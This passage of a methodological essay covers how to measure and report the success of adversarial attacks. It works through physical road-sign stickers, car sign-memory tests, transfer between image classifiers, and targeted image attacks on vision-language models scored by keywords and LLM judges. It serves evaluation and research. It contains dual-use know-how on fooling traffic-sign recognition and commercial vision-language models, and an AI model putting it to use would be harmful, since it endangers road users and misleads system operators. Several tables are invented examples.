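where σ is the standard deviation of the true rate from one clip to another and n(eff) is the effective number of frames in each clip. Longer clips shrink only the second term. In the table, the target rate is 55%, σ is 15 points and ρ is 0.9.

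| Invented test | Total frames | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 clips of 1,000 frames | 2,000 | 11.7 points |
| 2 clips of 10,000 frames | 20,000 | 10.7 points |
| 20 clips of 100 frames | 2,000 | 5.9 points |

Filming ten times as long gains one point of precision. Spreading the original number of frames over 20 clips halves the error.

The tester doesn't need to know σ or ρ, because resampling whole clips accounts for both. With 20 clips, a program draws 20 at random with replacement, keeping all the frames of each clip together. It adds up the three counts, calculates the three rates, and repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting target rates is the interval. The same draws give intervals for the other rates and for any difference between them. If the tester filmed an attack and a control along the same route, each pair of clips has to stay together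 in the draw.

The method needs enough clips, or its interval will be too narrow. With one clip, every draw is identical and the interval has zero width. With five, it is typically about 63% as wide as a standard interval based on the five clips' rates, and with 20, about 91%. The clips also have to differ in the ways that the claim covers. Twenty recordings of one keyboard on one afternoon, for example, provide little evidence about other keyboards.

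### The road-sign study

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They altered road signs with posters and with black and white stickers meant to pass for graffiti. To design the alterations, they photographed signs under different conditions, added artificial changes in brightness and position, and searched for one pattern that made the target class likely across all these images. The loss they minimised contained only the target class, as in the attack on the printed turtle.

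They trained two small classifiers. LISA-CNN recognises 17 types of American sign and was right on 91% of its test images. GTSRB-CNN recognises German signs, except that they replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and was right on 95.7%. They also attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with stickers on a microwave and a coffee mug.

For the stationary tests with signs, they used a grid of 15 positions:

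| Distance | Angles |
|---|---|
| 5 feet | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| 10 feet | 0°, 15°, 30° |
| 15 and 20 feet | 0°, 15° |
| 25, 30 and 40 feet | 0° |

At each position they compared a photograph x of the clean sign with a photograph x′ of the altered one. In the earlier notation, their success rate is

#{C(x) = y and C(x′) = y\*} / #{C(x) = y}.

This is the target rate over clean-correct inputs, with the clean photograph taken from the same distance and angle.

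The formula excludes errors caused by an awkward viewing position. Eykholt and colleagues say it ensures that the perturbation caused the misclassification, but they report no control sticker to test whether any sticker would cause the same errors.

For LISA-CNN the formula made no difference, because the model recognised the clean signs from every position. It mattered more in an early round of tests by Feng and colleagues, who took five photographs from each of the same 15 positions. Their classifier failed on every clean photograph from 5 feet at 45° and 60°. With the stickers on, it gave the target class in 66 of 75 photographs (88%). Excluding those two positions raises the rate to 98.5% (64 of 65).

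Eykholt and colleagues report a success rate for each attack and list the model's top two answers for every position. The breakdowns below come from counting those answers. The last column shows the number of hits in which the model's confidence in the target was at least 50%.

| Altered object → target | Target | Other | Correct | Confident hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, poster → speed limit 45 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
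| Stop sign, graffiti stickers → speed limit 45 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Stop sign, art stickers → speed limit 45 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Right-turn sign, faded arrow → stop | 11 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop sign, art stickers → speed limit 80 (GTSRB-CNN) | 12 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Microwave → phone (Inception-v3) | 9 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Coffee mug → cash machine (Inception-v3) | 10 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The altered right-turn sign and the stop sign with graffiti stickers have similar target rates, 73% and 67%. But the model never classified the right-turn sign correctly, whereas it classified the stop sign correctly from four positions. Most of the non-target errors were classes similar to the true one. Three of the four for the right-turn sign were "added lane", another warning sign, and all four for the coffee mug were "pitcher".

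Many of the right-turn hits had very low confidence. From 5 feet at 30°, "stop" was the top answer with a confidence of 0.13, tied with "yield" to two decimal places. An even spread over the 17 classes would give each one 0.06. A system that ignored answers with confidence below 0.5 would have registered 1 hit out of 15 instead of 11 out of 15.

With so few photographs, the intervals are wide. If the 15 positions were random draws, the graffiti stickers' 67% would have a Wilson interval from 42% to 85%. But the positions were not random, and ten of them are 15 feet or less from the sign. The graffiti stickers produced the target class in all seven photographs taken from 15 feet or more, but in only three of the eight taken from 10 feet or less. A grid with more distant positions would have given a higher rate.

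For the drive-by tests, Eykholt and colleagues fixed a smartphone to a car and began filming about 250 feet from the sign. They drove towards it on a straight road at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. The clean sign was classified correctly in every frame they used. LISA-CNN gave the target class in 100% of frames with the poster and 84.8% with the art stickers. Against GTSRB-CNN, the art stickers had a reported success rate of 87.5%. They write only that this attack "fools the classifier", but they say their drive-by tests use a formula similar to the paired one, so this is probably a target rate too.

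Eykholt and colleagues give neither the number of frames behind the 84.8% nor the model's answers in the remaining frames. If the 84.8% comes from a single count, there were at least 33 frames, since no smaller number gives that percentage. Even if 33 frames were independent, 28 hits would give a confidence interval from 69% to 93%. Successive frames on one approach are unlikely to be independent, and the paper mentions only two recordings for the clean sign and two for the test on GTSRB-CNN.

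### Cropping the sign and dropping frames

A classifier needs a picture that shows mostly the sign, so Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand. They later repeated the art-sticker test with partly random crops that always included most of the sign.

| Art stickers on a stop sign | Target | Other | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, cropped by hand | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| LISA-CNN, random crops | 70% | 20% | 10% |
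| GTSRB-CNN, cropped by hand | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| GTSRB-CNN, random crops | 60% | 40% | 0% |

For GTSRB-CNN, careless cropping lowered the target rate by 20 points and raised the misclassification rate from 87% to 100%. Some of the new errors may come from the cropping alone, and a row for clean signs with random crops would have shown how many.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made a more basic objection to cropping. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on photographs and videos from an early version of the road-sign study. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. In their view, an attack on a classifier of closely cropped signs poses no particular threat, because a car has to find the sign first. Cropping tightly and resizing to 32 × 32 pixels removes most of the effect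 of distance and angle, which the attack was supposed to survive. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the pattern appears in a different part of the box each time.

Lu and colleagues give no counts and say that the effects are too strong for significance tests to be worthwhile. Their test could also show only whether the detectors still recognised a stop sign, because COCO, the dataset used to train their version of YOLO, has a class for stop signs but none for speed limits, the attack's target. They did not claim that detectors are immune, only that nobody had yet fooled one with a physical object. Chen and colleagues did so the following year with signs designed for Faster R-CNN. Lu and colleagues' objection still holds for the original signs, and for any claim about a whole car that relies on hand-cropped pictures.

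A tester can avoid hand-cropping by letting a detector find the sign and passing the boxed region to the classifier. But then some frames will have no box, and the tester has to decide whether to count them. Suppose the detector finds a clean sign in all 40 frames of a video and an altered one in 30 of 40, and the classifier gives the target class for 24 of those 30. The target rate is 80% if the frames without a box are dropped. Over all 40 frames, the target rate is 60%, and the sign goes undetected in another 25%. Since the detector always found the clean sign, the missing boxes are probably an effect of the attack.

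Feng and colleagues used this arrangement in the final version of their study, where they call their method GRAPHITE. They cropped the signs with YOLOv3, and when it couldn't crop a distant sign, they cropped it by hand instead of dropping the frame. The number of frames therefore doesn't depend on the detector, which is appropriate for a claim about the classifier. For a claim about the car, the hand-cropped frames belong under "undetected", because a car relies on its detector to find the sign.

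Their drive-by tests, again using every tenth frame, report the number of frames.

| Target for the altered stop sign | Frames | Target rate | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 40 | 97.5% | 39 |
| Pedestrians | 39 | 82.1% | 32 |
| Turn left ahead | 42 | 19% | 8 |

The first two results are in the main text and average 90%. The third is in an appendix, and including it lowers the average to 66%.

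The choice of the first and last frame can also change the result. When Feng and colleagues digitally raised the contrast and lowered the brightness of the "turn left ahead" video, the number of hits rose from 8 to 20 of the 42 frames, including the last 11. Counting only those last 11 frames would have given a success rate of 100%. In one of their earlier drive-bys, the only miss in 30 frames was the first, taken while the car was still turning onto the straight. Testers should therefore fix the starting distance, the stopping point and the interval between frames beforehand. Eykholt and colleagues also tried every fifteenth frame and saw no significant change in their success rates.

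The car's speed also affects the result, because a slow car produces more frames per foot of road. If a car covers 200 feet at 20 miles an hour and the last 50 feet at 5, half of the frames come from those last 50 feet. An attack that works only at a distance will then look worse than it would if the car had kept a steady speed. Reporting the three rates separately for each distance range removes this effect.

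### The order of the frames

A single rate also doesn't show the order of the outcomes. In the two invented videos below, the model gives the target class in 550 of 1,000 frames and the correct class in the rest. The two answers alternate almost perfectly in one video, while in the other all 550 target-class frames are consecutive.

| | Spread evenly | One long run |
|---|---|---|
| Target rate | 55% | 55% |
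| Longest run of the target | 2 frames | 550 frames |
| Longest run of the correct class | 1 frame | 450 frames |
| Majority vote in each block of 20 frames | 50 target | 27 target, 22 correct, 1 tie |
| Same answer for a full second (30 frames) | Never | Target for 18 seconds, correct for 15 |

Which attack is worse depends on how the system uses the frames. Eykholt and colleagues expect a car to classify every few frames and take a simple majority vote. With the evenly spread 55%, the target wins every block, so the attack always succeeds. At an evenly spread 45%, the target would lose every block and voting would stop the attack completely. Voting barely changes the result for the long run. A system that acts only after a full second of consistent answers would never respond to the evenly spread target, but with the long run it would have 18 seconds in which to act.

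The report should also state the voting rule, because with three outcomes, one can have the most votes without having more than half. In the video of a coffee mug filmed through Li and colleagues' sticker, the model gave the target class, "candle", in 427 frames and the correct class in 330. "Candle" was the most common answer, but it fell short of a majority.

The simplest way to show the order of the outcomes is a strip with one narrow cell per frame, coloured by outcome, with time or distance along the bottom. Readers can see whether the hits come in runs and at what distance the attack stops working. The lengths of the longest target run and the longest correct run summarise the strip in two numbers. The correct run matters as much as the target run, because in some cars a few correct frames in a row are enough to defeat the attack.

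### Cars that remember a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found such cars when they tested four recent car models from popular brands. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory for the full 60 seconds in every trial, and cleared it only after passing the sign's position.

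Such a memory makes it harder to hide a real sign, because the attack has to work for the whole approach, but easier to create a false one, because the attack needs to work only briefly. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that always fails in one half of the approach and always works in the other. Its success rate is 50% when averaged over the frames. For the whole system, it is 0% if the aim is to hide a sign and 100% if the aim is to create one.

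To estimate these rates from ordinary frame counts, they divide the approach into n segments of equal length and measure the success rate f(i) in each. The car covers a distance d at speed v and needs a time t to memorise a sign, so there are d/(vt) moments at which it could do so. They then calculate

hiding: ∏ f(i)^(d/(nvt))

creating: 1 − ∏ (1 − f(i))^(d/(nvt)),

where ∏ means multiplying over all the segments. They rebuilt the method of the road-sign study as a hiding attack and tested it on the model it was designed for. It worked in 100% of frames from 25 to 30 metres away but only 10% from 5 to 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%, and the estimated rate for a whole system was 6.6%.

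The formulas multiply the rates, which assumes that success in one segment is independent of success in the next. The same assumption fails for neighbouring frames. With a 50% rate and one chance to memorise the sign in each of five segments, the formulas give 3% for hiding and 97% for creating. If the attack instead worked throughout half of the drives and failed throughout the other half, both rates would be 50%. A tester who has filmed enough complete drives can skip the formulas and count the drives in which the correct sign never appeared for long enough to be memorised.

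A targeted attack on a real sign, such as one that turns "stop" into "speed limit 45", probably has to meet both conditions. The graffiti stickers might well fail, because all four photographs that the model still classified as a stop sign were taken from within 10 feet, and a car that memorised the sign there could still display it, whatever it had detected earlier. By contrast, Wang and colleagues tried no display shorter than one second, so the single frame in which Chen and colleagues' detector recognised their "person" sign on the road might not have been enough.

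Wang and colleagues also drove the four cars past stop signs and speed-limit signs carrying hiding attacks from three published methods. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times each. Clean signs appeared on the display in all 15 drives. The attacks worked in all three drives for two combinations, both with stop signs and the same car, and in none of the drives for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

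They write that they can't calculate the statistical significance of a single combination, because its three results are identical and have no variance. But by the rule for zero counts, no successes in three drives is compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. So the 28 failures don't show that those attacks never work. If the six successful drives had fallen at random among the 90, they would have filled exactly two combinations about once in 1.4 million tries, so the two successes are hard to attribute to chance. Still, three drives on one afternoon with one printed pattern provide little more evidence than a single clip, and another print might behave differently.

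An attack that creates a sign has since succeeded much more often on commercial systems. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that the car recognises as a particular road sign. It reports 97% success with two types of sign on the systems of two leading car brands. This is compatible with the 6.7%, because the two attacks have opposite aims and a system that remembers signs would favour the newer one.

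The correct answer in a test like this one is "no sign", which again raises the question of which labels to accept as correct. Ma and colleagues showed people pictures made with an earlier method, and 68% of participants identified them as ordinary traffic signs. If most people see a stop sign, a car that reports one is arguably correct.

For cars that keep detected signs in memory, it makes sense to count results by drive. Each drive should continue past the sign's position so that the sign is cleared from the car's memory before the next drive starts. Otherwise, one early detection could carry over and be counted as a separate success in several drives.

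## Testing on other models, including models that answer in words

Attackers can rarely inspect the internals of a commercial system, so they usually compute a perturbation on their own model and then try it on the system. Researchers call this transfer. Many papers call the second model the "target model", which readers can easily confuse with the target class, so it is safer to call the first the "source model" and the second the "receiving model".

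When altered images are tested on a second model, the number of errors often exceeds the number of target-class answers. An image causes an error if it falls anywhere outside the region that the second model assigns to the correct class, but it produces the target only if it falls inside one particular region out of a thousand, and that region may be somewhere else in the second model. A perturbation that always produces the target on its source model may therefore cause many errors on another model but almost never produce the target.

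### The matching rate

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested whether targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs transfer between networks. They took 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly and hand-picked a target class for each, far in meaning from the true class. They computed perturbations using one network and tested the perturbed photographs on the other four. They also computed perturbations using four networks at once and tested them on the fifth. Their "matching rate" is how often the network being tested gives the target class.

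| Perturbations | Measure | On the source models | On other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one source | Misclassification rate | 100% | 61% to 95% |
| Targeted, one source | Matching rate | 100% | 0% to 4% |
| Untargeted, four sources | Misclassification rate | 100% | 94% to 100% |
| Targeted, four sources | Matching rate | 63% to 99% | 11% to 46% |

Perturbations made with one source network often caused errors on other networks but rarely produced the target class. With four source networks, the matching rate on the fifth network rose to between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50). The four-network perturbations were larger, but this doesn't explain the gain, because one-network perturbations of about the same size still matched at most 5% of the time. Random noise, the control, had a matching rate of 0% on all five networks. If a match only requires the target to be among the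 model's top five classes, the four-network range rises to between 32% and 88% for the same images.

To see why target labels fail to transfer between networks, Liu and colleagues changed one photograph step by step in two directions and mapped each network's predictions. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline on every network, which fits the finding that errors transfer. Farther out, the networks gave different labels to the same altered image. No map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attack limited to those directions could not have reached most targets. On another map, drawn along a perturbation built on four networks, the target regions of those four lay in nearly the same place, and the fifth network had a much smaller target region there.

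Two networks can also give the same wrong label when no one has chosen it as a target. When two networks misclassified an image with an untargeted perturbation, they gave it the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair. If a tester picks a target that many networks tend to confuse with the true class, some of the matches will come from this shared tendency. Distant targets, like those in this study, make that less likely.

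The table's untargeted and targeted rows describe different perturbations, so they can't form a three-way breakdown. Liu and colleagues did count both outcomes for the same set of targeted adversarial images, which they sent to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service whose model and training data they didn't know.

| Targeted perturbations built on | Related to the true class | Close to the target | Other |
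|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 43% | 2% | 55% |
| Four networks | 24% | 18% | 58% |

(They give the "close to the target" rates and the total error rates, 57% and 76%. The rest follows by subtraction, if every answer close to the target was also an error.)

The two error rates differ by 19 points, and the target accounts for 16 of those points. The second set also had larger perturbations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of source networks. Three quarters of the errors the second set caused were still not close to the target.

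Clarifai has its own set of labels and returns several for each picture, so the researchers had to judge how close these were to the target class. For a picture of a pug perturbed towards "sea lion", it returned "sea seal" and "ocean", which most people would accept as close. For a dogsled perturbed towards "rose hip", it returned "cherry", "branch" and "fruit", which a strict judge might not accept.

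### Newer attacks, one receiving model at a time

Later methods look for perturbations that survive many random changes to the image, or that make the image resemble the target class inside the source model as well as in its final answer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* tested many of these methods on 1,000 images, with each pixel changed by at most 16 steps out of 255, less than in the 2016 perturbations. The table gives target rates for four methods, in percent. The first three used only ResNet-50 as the source.

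| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Visformer | Adversarially trained network | Reported average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 100 | 80.5 | 41.5 | 93.6 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| Everywhere | 99.8 | 64.2 | 23.0 | 72.6 | 0.2 | 41.3 |
| SU | 100 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Ensemble method of Liu and colleagues | 99.7 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 26.2 |

Targeted transfer between ordinary networks is therefore no longer rare. L2T reached the target more often than not on six of the seven undefended receiving models. (The benchmark's text calls Everywhere the best method on nearly all models, but in its own table L2T does at least as well on all thirteen.)

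The averages are hard to interpret, so a reader who wants to know about a particular model needs the row for that model. They include the source model, and without it SU's average drops from 10.8% to 3.4%. The 2016 ensemble method has a higher average than SU, but that average combines four rates between 40% and 99.7% with nine below 1%. SU does better than the ensemble method on all four of the benchmark's transformers, a newer type of network that includes ViT and Visformer.

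The choice of source model matters as much. In *Appendix for Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Li, Wang and colleagues used one method to build perturbations on four source models and tested each set on eleven other models. The mean target rate was 58.7% with ResNet-50 as the source and 20.2% with VGG-16. Perturbations built on ResNet-50 had a target rate of 94.1% on the closely related ResNet-101 and 21.7% on DeiT, a transformer. Transfer also isn't symmetric, since the rate was 74.5% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 and 38.4% in the other direction. A transfer table should therefore name the source of each perturbation and show how often each receiving model gives the correct answer, the target class or another wrong class.

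Testers should also save the altered images as ordinary files before running the receiving model on them. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* notes that several studies skip this step and test unrounded pixel values, although an attacker usually has to send an image file.

### Conditional transfer rates

The benchmark's untargeted results can make an adversarially trained network look easy to fool, because they count any wrong label as a success, even on images the network gets wrong without an attack. I-FGSM, a weak attack, had a success rate of 39.7% on the adversarially trained network and 7.5% on ViT. EMI-FGSM, a stronger attack, raised the rate on ViT to 25.2% but the rate on the adversarially trained network only to 43.6%. Most of the 39.7% therefore probably consists of images that the network gets wrong anyway.

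Conditional rates remove such errors. Let F be the source model and G the receiving model, with x, x′, y and y\* as before. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, defines the two transfer rates as

targeted: P[G(x′) = y\* | F(x) = G(x) = y and F(x′) = y\*]

untargeted: P[G(x′) ≠ y | F(x) = G(x) = y and F(x′) ≠ y].

The tester keeps only images that both models classify correctly when clean and on which the attack succeeds against the source model. The rate is the share of these images on which the attack also succeeds against the receiving model. Other work uses the joint probability, which is the share of all images that both models classify correctly when clean and on which the attack succeeds against both. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny explains that the joint probability also depends on how accurate the two models are and how well the attack works on the source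 model.

In this invented example, a tester runs 1,000 images with targeted perturbations on a receiving model.

| Result on the source model | Images | Target on receiving model | Other | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 600 | 180 | 240 | 180 |
| Other wrong class | 100 | 3 | 57 | 40 |
| Correct | 100 | 1 | 19 | 80 |
| Excluded: a model was wrong on the clean image | 200 | 26 | 114 | 60 |
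| Total | 1,000 | 210 | 430 | 360 |

The same run supports several different rates.

| Images counted | Target rate | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded on the source (conditional) | 180/600 = 30% | 480/700 = 69% |
| Both models correct on the clean image | 184/800 = 23% | 500/800 = 62.5% |
| All images | 210/1,000 = 21% | 640/1,000 = 64% |
| Joint probability | 180/1,000 = 18% | 480/1,000 = 48% |

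Including the 200 images on which the attack failed on the source model lowers the targeted rate from 30% to 23%, because the receiving model gives the target class for only four of them. Subtracting one conditional rate from the other doesn't give the rate of other wrong classes, because one is calculated over 600 images and the other over 700.

The conditional rate suits an attacker who first checks each image on their own model and sends only the ones that work there, but it is a poor measure of the method as a whole. If an attack reaches the target on 10 of 1,000 images on its source model, and nine of those also reach it on the other model, its conditional rate is 90% even though it almost always fails. A tester who reports a conditional rate should also give the number of images it is based on. With several source models, the tester also has to state whether success on the source means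 reaching the target on all of them or on at least one.

Many papers apply only some of these conditions. *Season* (2026), a study of untargeted attacks, draws 5,000 images that the source model classifies correctly and tests them on eight other models, so those models' mistakes on clean images can still count as transfer. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the target is in the receiving model's top five, but also reports a rate that excludes images whose clean version already met that rule.

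Li, Wang and colleagues used the strictest filter, keeping 2,000 images that all their models classified correctly with an average confidence above 90%. When they applied the same filter to the images from a 2017 competition, which many attack studies use, fewer than 400 remained. Rates measured on such easy images may not hold for harder ones.

### Five outcomes for an answer in words

Vision-language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, take in a picture and answer in free text. Attacks on them are usually transfer attacks, because the companies don't publish the models. The attacker normally picks a target image instead of a class and tries to make the model describe that image.

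An answer can describe both the original picture and the target, as with Kelpie's altered functions, so the tester has to judge each match separately. Models can also refuse to answer. The table shows one invented answer of each kind, for a photograph of a dog asleep on a sofa and a target image of a red bus in a city.

| Invented answer | Original described | Target described | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
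| "A brown dog is sleeping on a grey sofa." | Yes | No | Original |
| "A red bus is driving through a city." | No | Yes | Target |
| "A dog lies on a sofa under a poster of a red bus." | Yes | Yes | Both |
| "A bowl of fruit is standing on a table." | No | No | Neither |
| "I'm not able to describe this image." | n/a | n/a | Refusal |

Every answer gets one outcome, so the five rates add up to 1. "Original" corresponds to the correct rate, "target" to the target rate and "neither" to the other rate. As with Kelpie, whether "both" counts as a success depends on what the attacker needs.

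The tester should list beforehand which details count as describing each picture. This is easy for the dog and the bus, but if both pictures show a street, "street" is evidence for neither. Any detail the pictures share must be left off both lists, just as a classifier's target class can't also be one of the labels accepted as correct.

"Neither" includes both clear descriptions of something else and vague answers such as "a blurry, abstract pattern", and it helps to count these separately. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines failed attacks by three older methods. The text gives the share of vague answers as around 20%, but the table shows 6% to 76%, depending on the attack and the model, with 45% to 76% on Google's Gemini 2.0. In those cases the attacks missed the target but often made the description useless, which a score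 that measures only resemblance to the target can't show.

A model refuses when it declines to describe the picture, whereas an answer such as "I can't make out what this shows" is vague. Some studies report refusals. For example, Li, Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Google's Bard that had a 22% success rate and a 5% rejection rate.

The wording of the question also affects the breakdown. A model asked for a one-line caption may name only the most prominent thing, so some pictures that would count as "both" with a longer description will count as "target" or "original". To support a claim that the original has disappeared, the tester should ask for a full description.

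### Keywords, similarity scores and judges

Recent studies mostly reduce these outcomes to one number. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested their method, M-Attack, on 100 images and scored the answers in two ways. For the first, people wrote several keywords for each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checked which keywords the answer matched. The researchers reviewed 20% of these results by hand. For the second, the model under attack captioned both the attacked image and the target image, and a language model rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted as success.

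| Rule for success | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating above 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| At least one keyword | 82% | 75% | 31% |
| Over half of the keywords | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| All keywords | 13% | 11% | 3% |

The paper's title claims a success rate of over 90%, which holds for the judge's ratings on OpenAI's models. By the strictest rule, the same attack succeeded on 13% of the same pictures on GPT-4o. Neither extreme is wrong, but the 95% rate counts answers that had something in common with the target, while the 13% rate counts only answers that included every listed detail.

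*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of judge, with a threshold of 0.5, on 1,000 pairs of pictures. PRAFAttack, the strongest existing method it tested, succeeded on 31.9% of pairs on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 45.5% on Gemini 4 Argon and 69.1% on Claude Opus 5.5. The paper's own method, which gives the attack a better starting point, raised these rates to 36.8%, 50.7% and 72.1%. Claude had the highest rate and GPT the lowest, the reverse of the 2025 study. The attacks, judges and thresholds also differ between the studies, so this isn't evidence of a trend, but in both studies an average over the three models would describe none of them well.

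The type of picture also matters. PRAFAttack's rate on GPT-6.1 Sol fell to 16.4% when Shahgir and colleagues used photographs from a different collection, ObjectNet.

Neither study's score measures whether the answer still describes the original. A success rate of 60% could mean 60 "target" answers in 100, 60 "both" answers, or any mixture of the two. *MAA* (2025), a study of attacks without a target, uses CLIP, a model that places texts with similar meanings close together, to compare the answer for the attacked picture with the answer for the clean one. This measures how far the description has drifted from the original but not whether it has moved towards anything in particular. Comparing each answer with both the target and the answer for the clean picture would come much closer to distinguishing the five outcomes.

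The reference caption is another weak point. Li, Zhao and colleagues compare the attacked picture's caption with the receiving model's own caption of the target image, as do Shahgir and colleagues. If that model describes everything in general terms, such as "an animal outdoors", its captions will resemble one another even when the pictures don't. Using the same human-written description of the target image for every receiving model avoids this.

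### How a loose threshold counts partial resemblance

If the keywords are "kid, eating, cake", the answer "A woman is eating lunch in a garden" matches one of the three, so it passes the loosest keyword rule, although it mentions neither a child nor a cake. A judge might well rate it at 0.3 or 0.4. If the original photograph showed a woman having a picnic, the answer would be correct and would still count as a successful attack.

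*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested M-Attack on four models with 1,000 image pairs, and its results show how many answers can depend on the threshold.

| Success threshold | Mean of four models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 50% | 54% | 24% |
| Above 0.7 | 22% | 23% | 3% |
| Above 0.8 | 11% | 12% | 1% |

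More than half of the answers that pass at 0.3 fail at 0.7. Reporting the mean rating doesn't solve the problem, because it was almost the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.37) and GPT-5 mini (0.36), even though their success rates at 0.3 differ by 30 points. For GPT-5 mini to have a mean of 0.36 with so few high ratings, the 76% of answers that failed at 0.3 must have averaged about 0.24 or more. Many were therefore just below the threshold, and lowering it to 0.2 would have turned a large share of them into successes. A tester should fix one threshold in advance and publish the full distribution of ratings. The tester should also state whether a rating of exactly 0.3 passes, since judges tend to give round numbers.

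### Checking the judge

A judge needs controls, just as an attack does. The simplest is to score the clean pictures against their assigned targets. If the judge finds the bus in 8% of answers about unaltered pictures of dogs, sofas and gardens, then 8 points of the success rate would occur without an attack. The tester can also ask the model to describe each target image twice and have the judge compare the two answers. They won't be identical, because *MAA* notes that such models answer the same input differently at different times, but nearly all the pairs should pass. If only 85% pass, a perfect attack would also score about 85%.

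Shahgir and colleagues ran an older method, AnyAttack, on the same pictures, and their published results for it are close to a control. Averaged over six openly available models, AnyAttack had a success rate of 0.4% and a mean rating of 0.05, while PRAFAttack, using the same three source models as the researchers' own method, reached 61.6%. AnyAttack's perturbations evidently did very little, so the judge must rarely have given 0.5 or more to an unrelated description. Almost all of PRAFAttack's 61.6% therefore reflects real movement towards the target image.

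The keyword score does less well on a similar check. In the tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, an older method called AttackVLM matched at least one keyword on GPT-4o for 8% of pictures, whether the largest change to a pixel was 4, 8 or 16 steps. Because the rate didn't grow with the perturbation, the matches were probably mostly coincidence. The judge's success rate for the same attack was only 1% or 2%.

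(AnyAttack is also a warning about comparing studies. It succeeded on 42% of pictures on GPT-4o in the 2025 tests. The threshold was lower there, but with a mean rating of 0.05 in the later study, that can't explain much of the gap. The rest must come from the models, the pictures or the way each group ran the attack.)

Another check is to score each answer against the target of another picture, chosen at random, as well as against its own target. This needs no further answers from the receiving model. If 60% of answers pass for their own target and 15% for a random one, the judge is lenient enough to match many unrelated pictures, and only the 45-point difference supports the claim that the attack determined the description. *MAA* uses a similar baseline for clean pictures, shuffling them to measure how similar two unrelated descriptions usually are.

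These controls can't show whether the judge agrees with people about partial matches, so someone has to read a sample of the answers. The readers should assign the five outcomes themselves, without knowing the judge's rating or whether the picture was attacked. It is best to sample separately from the answers that passed and those that failed. Suppose the judge passes 500 of 1,000 answers. People read 100 of these and agree that 80 describe the target, then read 100 of the failed answers and find four that the judge missed. The corrected target rate is

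0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 42%,

with a margin of about 4 points from the size of the human sample, compared with the judge's 50%. The correction applies only to the model whose answers people read. A judge may be more lenient with long, detailed answers than with short ones, and receiving models differ in how much they write.

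## Writing the report and checking someone else's

A tester can report a targeted attack in about a page. In the invented example below, the attack is a lens sticker with six printed dots, meant to make an ImageNet classifier label teapots "padlock". The tester filmed 20 teapots through three covers: a blank transparent sheet, a sticker with six random dots and the attack sticker. The tester recorded one 50-frame clip of each teapot through each cover.

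### An invented report

The report starts with the counts.

| Cover on the lens | Correct | Target | Other | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank sheet | 940 | 0 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Random dots | 760 | 20 | 220 | 1,000 |
| Attack sticker | 240 | 560 | 200 | 1,000 |

Raw counts let readers calculate any rate they want and check that each row adds up. If a row doesn't add up, the tester has probably dropped some frames or counted some twice. The first two rows are baselines for the third. The classifier made errors in 6% of frames through the blank sheet, 24% through random dots and 76% through the attack sticker. Random dots therefore account for 18 points of the 70-point rise from the blank sheet to the attack sticker, and the arrangement of the sticker's dots accounts for the other 52.

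The headline sentence comes next, and the abstract should repeat it.

> Through the attack sticker, the classifier labelled teapots "padlock" in 56% of frames (95% interval 39% to 73%, from 20 clips), gave another wrong class in 20% and gave the correct class in 24%. Through random dots, it labelled them "padlock" in 2% of frames.

"A 76% success rate" would also be correct by one common definition, but readers might mistake it for the target rate. The interval is based on the differences between clips. It includes 50%, so the tester can't claim that the sticker would work in most frames for teapots in general, although it did in this test. Treating the 1,000 frames as independent would have given an interval of 53% to 59% and made that claim look justified.

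The report then lists the classes under "other".

| Other class | Blank sheet | Random dots | Attack sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
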